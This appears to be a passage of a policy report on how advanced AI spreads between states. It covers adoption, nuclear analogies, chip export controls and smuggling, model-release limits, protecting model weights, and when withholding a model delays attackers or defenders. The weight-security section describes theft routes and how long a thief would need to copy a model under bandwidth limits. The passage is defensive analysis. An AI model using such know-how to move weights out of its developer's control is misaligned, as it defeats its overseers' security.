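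Ukraine has no frontier AI developer, but it has used AI to guide drones, with software that runs on cheap chips on board. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that this guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Ukraine also had combat units that worked directly with engineers and changed their methods quickly. But Russia adapted too, and drones had not decided the war by the end of 2025. The models used are also small and specialised, so the case is weak evidence of what a frontier model would add.

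The hacking results are a harder test of the theory. An attack that costs $42 needs little money and, it seems, little organisation, so the theory predicts that the ability will spread widely and fast. But in a military cyber operation, attackers must also choose targets, keep access for months without being noticed and time the damage to fit a wider plan. AISI ran its tests in simulations, and they covered none of these tasks.

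Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, raises productivity only as many industries adopt it, which takes decades. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. Japan led several electronics industries in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely. For AI, Ding would therefore look at how many competent engineers a country has outside its top laboratories.

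Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that a country can lead in inventing AI without leading in adopting it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked the United States only 24th in the share of working-age people using AI, at 28 percent, compared with 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates. This is a crude measure, since someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as an engineer directing a team of AI agents. Heavy use is growing very fast. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models, and found that weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens (pieces of text) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. However, about half of the traffic that OpenRouter could classify was for programming, so this growth is a long way from adoption across the economy.

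The commercial reward for being first can fade quickly. On the same marketplace, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. These customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so a leader's advantage probably lasts longer among large companies with contracts. Still, this rapid turnover favours Ding's view. A country that buys or downloads each new model soon after its release may get most of the economic benefit without ever having the best one.

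Cheap models should help a country spread AI widely, and until recently China had the price advantage. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, against $12.50 for the Claude model it matched. By December, on a different set of tasks from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. In Huxiu's view, Chinese companies still lead in putting AI into industry and consumer products.

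AI may not follow the historical pattern Ding describes, mainly because AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own invention. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. OpenAI's researchers now each get an average of 5.7 working days of labour from AI agents every day, up from half a day. If this use of AI is what has sped up Anthropic's progress, as METR believes, adoption inside a few laboratories could widen a country's lead long before its factories or army change. AI agents could also do some of the work of fitting AI into other businesses, which has always needed large numbers of engineers. Ding's argument would still hold for the economy as a whole, but a rival government that waited for signs of broad adoption might notice the shift in power too late.

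## Why did so few states build nuclear weapons, and do the same causes apply to AI?

When a reporter asked about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban in March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might have to deal with "15 or 20 or 25 nations" that had the bomb (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He was arguing for a treaty, and meant the numbers as a warning of what could happen without one.

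Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists these nine and estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. By the historian Alex Wellerstein's dates, five of them had tested a weapon by 1964, so only four of today's nuclear states emerged in the six decades since. A tenth state, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and later dismantled it.

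Many more states considered building nuclear weapons than built them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 countries explored a programme but never launched one, and seven launched one but never acquired deliverable weapons.

### Why the bomb spread slowly

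The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is making the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a state usually needs thousands of centrifuges to concentrate it. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a state then has to separate it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Few countries could supply the plants for either route. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of the bomb through the dealings of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept suppliers from competing to sell. But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, and about two thirds of them never did.

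The plants are also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large installations, whereas a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. Even so, they have missed a good deal, including an extensive secret programme in Iraq that came to light only in 1991. Allison and Herzog worry that AI will make programmes easier to hide by replacing scarce experts and helping to design smaller plants. Detection should improve too, but in the past it has mostly done so in bursts after a crisis.

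The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its effect is easy to overstate. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the treaty was weak at first because it had no effective verification and would expire after 25 years unless members extended it. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out, and four of them ended up with nuclear weapons. Members can also leave, as North Korea did in 2003. In November 2026, after American and Israeli attacks earlier that year, Iran's parliament debated leaving, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran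 refused to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to inspections in principle.

American protection gave many capable states less reason to want a bomb. West Germany and Japan could both have built one, but the United States had promised to defend them with its own. That promise also gave the United States leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw its protection. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure. Alliances still seem to work this way. Finland and Sweden have joined NATO since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and neither has started a bomb programme, although Tytti Erasto of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told DW that both countries, long supporters of nuclear disarmament, had changed their nuclear policies drastically since then.

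Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. A government that depends on the United States for trade or protection expects sanctions to hurt, so it never starts a programme. Only governments with little to lose go ahead, and they mostly carry on under sanctions, as North Korea did, which makes sanctions look like a failure. Miller tested this argument with a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting programmes but have not halted those already under way. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began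 programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

Reviewers of Miller's later book, in a roundtable for the scholarly forum ISSF, found the argument convincing. But countries that depend on American trade often depend on American protection too, so it is hard to tell whether a government held back because it feared sanctions or because it felt safe with an ally. New programmes might also have become rarer anyway, because most of the states that badly wanted a bomb had already begun by 1980.

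Finally, many governments had little interest in the bomb. It is expensive, has little use except to deter or threaten, and alarms the neighbours. Sweden worked towards one for about two decades and then stopped, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on conventional weapons. Argentina and Brazil let their nuclear rivalry lapse after both returned to civilian rule, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

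Nobody has worked out how much each of these causes contributed, because there are few cases to study and the same country often faced several pressures at once. When Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons program, for example, it relied on American arms, bought reactor fuel from the United States and had international inspectors in its plants.

### Are chips like fissile material?

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but that they share one important feature. Both depend on a scarce physical input, which for frontier models is advanced chips. The paper estimates that the United States and China together hold more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

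Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind adoption-capacity theory, and Lauren Kahn reject even this parallel in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. In their view, chips don't meet this condition. Smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they already have.

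Supporters of controls on compute reply that the supply chain for AI chips is extremely narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. It relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Uranium ore, by comparison, comes from more than a dozen countries. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the chain is narrow today but expect this to be temporary. (How well export controls on chips have worked so far is a separate question.)

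The comparison between chips and fissile material is a good one for training at the frontier, but it is weaker for less advanced AI. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the amount needed has changed little since 1945 because it depends mainly on physics. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, however, falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years. Every bomb also needs its own fissile material, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. Control over fissile material has limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades. Control over chips could delay the spread of a particular AI capability for some years, but it is unlikely to prevent it for that long.

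### What can outsiders see?

A large data centre is about as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. It needs a big site, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite pictures. But nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with enrichment plants and dealt with it by going inside and accounting for the uranium.

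Scholars disagree about how distinct the civil and military uses of nuclear technology are. Klyman and Piliero consider them clearly distinct, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has sought nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries aimed at keeping their programmes peaceful. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, consider the two uses hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for bombs. They cite a 1963 American intelligence estimate that described the early stages of a plutonium programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Both accounts seem right, but for different countries, because civil and military uses are hard to distinguish only if a country makes its own fuel.

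Renting access to an AI model is the closest equivalent to buying reactor fuel. It gives a country many of the benefits without giving it the weights, but it is a much weaker safeguard. Ordinary reactor fuel will not explode like a bomb, whereas a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, as Klyman and Piliero note. Customers can also use the rented model's outputs to train their own.

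If Vaynman and Volpe are right that civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, the success of nuclear inspections needs another explanation. Theirs comes from comparing 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They rated each on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology is hard to distinguish, and what they see will reveal other secrets if it is also highly integrated. Arms control should be hardest for technologies with both problems, which fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

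| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with close inspection | Cyber weapons, modern satellites: the dead zone |

Civilian and military nuclear programs were hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology had few uses. An inspector in a nuclear power station learned little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could tolerate inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider threat to security. They also saw a benefit in letting the Soviet Union check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

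Satellites were more difficult. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the Soviet Union, which often asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space. Yet the same two rivals signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, which suggests that technology mattered as well as politics.

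Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. To tell whether a model was military, an inspector might have to examine its code, training data and uses, which could expose a state's other weapons and its companies' products. For this reason, they reject an "IAEA for AI" in their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and give military AI systems recognisable features, such as distinct hardware.

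The satellite case is persuasive, but applying the theory to AI is an extrapolation, because the data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and AI is neither. The theory also fits some limits on AI better than others. A ban on military AI would fall in the dead zone, but inspectors might be able to check a limit on the number of chips in a data centre without reading any code. Export controls avoid the problem, since a supplier doesn't need the buyer's consent to refuse a sale.

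### Copying, demand and private ownership

Nuclear know-how has leaked too. The network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But each buyer still had to build a plant and learn to run it, and Libya gave up in 2003 without having done so. Klyman and Piliero add that large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice. A country can download an open-weight model and have a working product the same day without anyone else knowing.

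The difference in demand may be even more important. Only governments wanted bombs, and most decided they could do without them. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so a country can give up nuclear technology altogether at a tolerable economic cost. AI is useful to almost every kind of business. A government that renounced it would give up economic growth as well as weapons, so few are likely to renounce it voluntarily, the way Sweden renounced the bomb.

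Alliances and sanctions may carry over better, at least among America's friends. An ally with dependable access to American models has less need to develop its own, and would lose a lot if the United States cut it off. But China doesn't rely on American protection and already has a large AI industry, and on Miller's evidence, sanctions have not stopped programmes that were already under way. Miller (2019) also recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful once a state has struck a bargain. With AI, it is unclear what a state would have to do to earn that relief, short of giving up the technology.

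Governments built nuclear weapons, but companies build frontier AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments only two. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts the scientists of the Manhattan Project, whom the government isolated, with AI developers, who publish much of their work. Companies also want customers, and Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly getting around American export controls to sell to them.

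Governments can still control technology that private companies own. Private companies build fighter aircraft, for example, but cannot export them without permission. Only a handful of companies are near the AI frontier, so a government that wanted to restrict them would have few to deal with. The harder problem is that it might not want to, given how much of its economy depends on their success.

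### The missing test explosion

The NPT could define a nuclear-weapon state simply, as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Outsiders could also detect such explosions. The Modern War Institute essay recounts that after the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the air. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those filters.

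Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the value of nuclear weapons also jumps with the first bomb, because even a crude one puts a state in a completely different position from a state with none. AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so a three-year-old model is inferior but still useful. They allow that superintelligence might bring a sudden jump if it gave its creator a lasting advantage.

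Nuclear status is not always clear-cut. Israel has never admitted to having the bomb, and a state can master enrichment but stop just short of building a weapon, a strategy known as hedging. Still, few dispute that nine states have nuclear weapons. There is no comparable count for advanced AI, because the number depends on the level of capability one chooses as the threshold. A treaty against the spread of AI would have to set a threshold, and technical progress would soon make that threshold obsolete.

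### Electricity and cyber weapons

Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI that researchers at the University of Cambridge compiled. Electricity and cyber weapons are two of the most useful for thinking about how AI may spread.

If AI spreads like electricity, it will eventually reach every country, and no government will be able to stop it, but some countries will use it better than others. Jeffrey Ding's work on earlier technologies suggests that the balance of power will then shift over decades. A rival will have no single plant to bomb and no obvious moment to act. Horowitz and Kahn, who favour a version of this view, would govern AI through national regulators and standards bodies, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The comparison's main weakness is that AI, unlike electricity, already does part of the work of developing the technology further.

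Cyber weapons spread faster and less evenly than nuclear weapons, and they reach criminals as well as states. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within three months North Korea and Russia had used one of them in attacks that disrupted British hospitals and a Danish shipping company. If advanced AI capabilities spread the same way, they would leak within months, and the country that developed them might be among the victims.

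Governments that cannot prevent others from having cyber weapons have tried to agree on how they may be used. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and suggest a similar one on the use of AI in influence operations. The precedent is not very encouraging, since within about three years American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. AI models may also be harder to defend against than hacking tools, because a software update can make a stolen tool useless, but nobody can patch a model that is already on someone else's machines.

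The spread of AI hacking ability in 2026 looks most like the spread of cyber weapons. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and by November anyone could download a model of similar ability. Training a new frontier model is closer to the nuclear case, because it requires a scarce input and only American and Chinese companies are clearly near the top. Nuclear-style controls might therefore keep the number of frontier developers small for some years, but they would do little to limit how many states can run the previous year's models.

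## Can limits on chips and models slow the spread?

A government that restricts AI may want to keep a rival behind or to stop certain actors from ever getting a capability, and a policy can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the simple model of catching up, chip controls slow the follower's own research, which raises v, while restrictions on models slow diffusion, which lowers k. Both widen the gap. But a follower that keeps making even slow progress will eventually reach the leader's current level, so either kind of control only delays the spread of a capability. To prevent it, governments would have to permanently close every channel.

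### Export controls on chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and American officials lowered the limits a year later to cover them. In April 2025 officials blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, but allowed them again that summer.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. Greenberg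 Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates this requirement to November 2023. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance in May 2026 clarifying that it still applied. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* adds that data centres which had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

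The biggest reversal concerned the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Nvidia's latest. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the rule's cap on sales at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. Officials approved ten buyers, and the head of BIS pressed staff to work faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

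By then China's government was the main obstacle. It wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, while several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

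### Smuggled, rented and home-made computing power

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range seems fairly well supported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total higher, at about 2.7 million, partly because it includes computing power Chinese companies rent from Western providers. Smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that total.

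Customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But people other than smugglers also affect the total. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

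Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because the export rules covered chip shipments but not use over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. If so, the ban did not keep the best chips from the developers it was mainly meant to stop.

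On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this kind of remote access. Foreign data centres that serve customers from China and other restricted countries must now identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*). Exporters also need new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. That is roughly five times what Nvidia's licensed sales to China would total over a year at last quarter's rate, although some of the lost revenue would come from customers with no link to China.

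It is too early to know how well the rule works, but enforcement has been slow. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. They suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia had made deals worth $12 billion.

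China's own chips are the hardest part of its supply for the United States to cut off. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 average 390,000 H200-equivalents, less than half of what the January rule would have let Nvidia sell. Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to the H200 until late 2027.

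Forecasts for later years differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each finished chip also needs fast memory, which China is short of. Some American analysts would therefore focus more on restricting the machines that make chips. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that limits on chip sales reduce what China can buy today, while limits on machines hold back its own production for years.

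### How much delay did the chip controls buy?

Pilz and colleagues' figures for March 2025 imply that the United States had five times as much computing power in large AI clusters as China. Epoch AI finds that new global computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, a country with a fifth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had about 21 months earlier (2.3 doublings of nine months each).

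Chinese models, however, have trailed American ones by only about four to nine months in 2026. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of their chip shortage through better engineering, distillation or both. But the shortage does seem to hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI, perhaps by some months, but the evidence does not support a precise figure. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they had more money to spend. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the policy changed so often that its effects are hard to isolate.

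The controls may also have strengthened Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This effect is easy to exaggerate, since China's government was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022. But its refusal to allow imports of the H200s suggests that it now values a domestic chip industry more than a quick increase in computing power. If so, the United States has less influence over China's chip supply than it had in 2022, whether it tightens or loosens the controls.

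The chip controls provide almost no evidence about whether such limits can keep advanced AI from spreading to the rest of the world, because the United States has not really tried to do that. The AI Diffusion Rule might have tested this, but it never took full effect. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it repeated that the United States wants other countries to adopt its technology for legitimate purposes.

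Chip controls are also a weak barrier to running a finished model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that would cost $192 an hour. A government or a successful criminal gang could easily pay for this and find staff to manage it, but a small hospital might struggle.

### Limits on releasing models

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It covered certain advanced closed models and exempted open-weight models, so it would have restricted only models whose weights companies were already keeping private.

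The American government intervened more directly in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

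These events show that the American government can stop an American company from offering a hosted model within days. They provide little evidence about whether doing so slows a rival. Rivals can't distill a model while it is withdrawn, but this withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and Moonshot took four months to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking. The government also has no such power over a model whose weights are already public, or over a Chinese company that decides to publish its weights.

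Developers also restrict their own releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a more targeted method, in which the company offers one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

In 2019, OpenAI set a precedent by delaying the full release of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It published the largest version 264 days after announcing the model, but two young researchers from Brown University had released their own copy more than two months earlier. A frontier model is far more expensive to copy, but the effect of one company's restraint still depends on what the others do. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely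 publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, because the industry has no common standard. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 just eleven days after announcing it.

### Protecting the weights

Restrictions on release do little if someone can steal the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's systems and sets out five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and reaching it would take considerably more investment over several years.

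Some defences rely on the size of the file. If a developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about 26 days to copy a model of 2.8 terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. They would not stop an employee who walked out with a hard drive, so developers also need to restrict physical access to the weights.

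Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could keep out a superpower's spies. They argue that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Removing these researchers would drive talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would slow the work further. They recommend security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model because of their beliefs.

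Chinese developers also make progress by legal means and by distillation, so better security might prevent sudden jumps without changing the usual lag much.

### A strategy aimed at rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect controls to keep China from getting advanced AI. They would rely on deterrence against rival superpowers and aim nonproliferation measures mainly at terrorists and small pariah states.

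They want governments to know where every advanced chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that names the buyer, and the buyer would report any resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were still in place, with help from tamper-evident cameras. New firmware could let a chip estimate its position from the time that signals take to reach it from known places. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then shut itself down. Other chips might need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips so that nobody could secretly build a large cluster.

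Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. For hosted models, they favour filters on requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and government tests of the safeguards, with fuller access for researchers who have a legitimate need. They would also make developers partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm.

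The proposals for chips address a weakness in the export controls, since hundreds of thousands of chips have reached China despite them. But a terrorist group needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, and even a good tracking system could miss a few dozen. The ban on publishing weights might therefore do more to stop terrorists, but it would need China's agreement because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree out of self-interest, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. For hacking, though, it is already too late for a ban to stop the spread of models at the level of Mythos 5.

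They also accept that these measures are temporary. Governments could use the time gained to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and the measures are worth most if they do.

### Whom does withholding delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar another way. A state's hackers might steal the weights, distil the hosted model or buy access through a reseller. A hospital's IT department or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to do any of these. Restriction could therefore delay defenders like these for longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

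Commey models the wait for a substitute as an exponential random time. This means that the chance of getting one in the next month, for someone who still lacks it, is always the same. Suppose capable adversaries need three months on average and defenders twelve. Their monthly rates are then 1/3 and 1/12, and the probability that adversaries come first is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/12) = 4/5, or 80 percent.

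The probability that a group with rate λ still has no substitute after t months is e^(−λt). An immediate public release would account for the same share of the group's access at that point, because the group would have gained the rest without it.

| Months after the decision to withhold | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Added by release: adversaries | Added by release: defenders |
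|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 37 points | 78 points |
| 6 | 86% | 39% | 14 points | 61 points |
| 12 | 98% | 63% | 2 points | 37 points |

At six months, a public release would have added more than four times as much access for defenders as for capable adversaries. But the table leaves out opportunists, such as petty criminals who would never obtain the model unless it were free to download, and release adds close to 100 points of access for them. If a given amount of access lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets capable adversaries cause, release has a net benefit of 47 points at six months before counting opportunists. Withholding is still better if opportunists as a group would do more than about 47 percent as much harm as capable adversaries with the same access.

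Withholding a model also makes more sense when adversaries are slow to find substitutes, when the capability helps attackers much more than defenders, or when the possible harm is irreversible, as with an engineered virus. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the case for withholding depends on keeping it from other people who would misuse it.

A developer can also give selected defenders early access and publish the model later. This works only if they finish installing their protections before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose the early access lasts six months and adversaries again need three months on average. If the defenders need two months on average, they have about a 60 percent chance of finishing in time. If they need twelve months, the chance falls to 18 percent, and even unlimited early access would raise it only to 20 percent.

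Commey compared four policies, from permanent control to release with almost no restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent and permanent control in 18 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, permanent control came out best in 32 percent of cases, almost level with safeguarded open weights. In the original set, permanent control's share rose from 2.5 percent in the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in those with the most.

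The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, both often get one on the same day, when a company such as Moonshot publishes the weights of an AI model. The 80 percent figure would then overstate the adversaries' advantage, though they might still start using the AI model sooner.

Nobody has measured the waiting times. Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters in July 2026 shows that restrictions can hinder defenders during an attack, but it is a single case, and the company could fall back on an open-weight model. The same month, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that reports software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. The announcement did not include figures on how quickly they fix the flaws, which are needed to judge whether a head start for defenders is long enough.

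## Why might a state attack because a rival is growing stronger?

Limits on chips and models can delay a rival but are unlikely to stop it, so a government that fears what the rival will do with advanced AI may consider force. The usual reasoning is that it is better to fight now than later, when the odds will be worse, but this leaves out the option of not fighting at all. Much of the modern theory of preventive war is an attempt to explain why two governments in this position do not make a deal instead.

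### The puzzle

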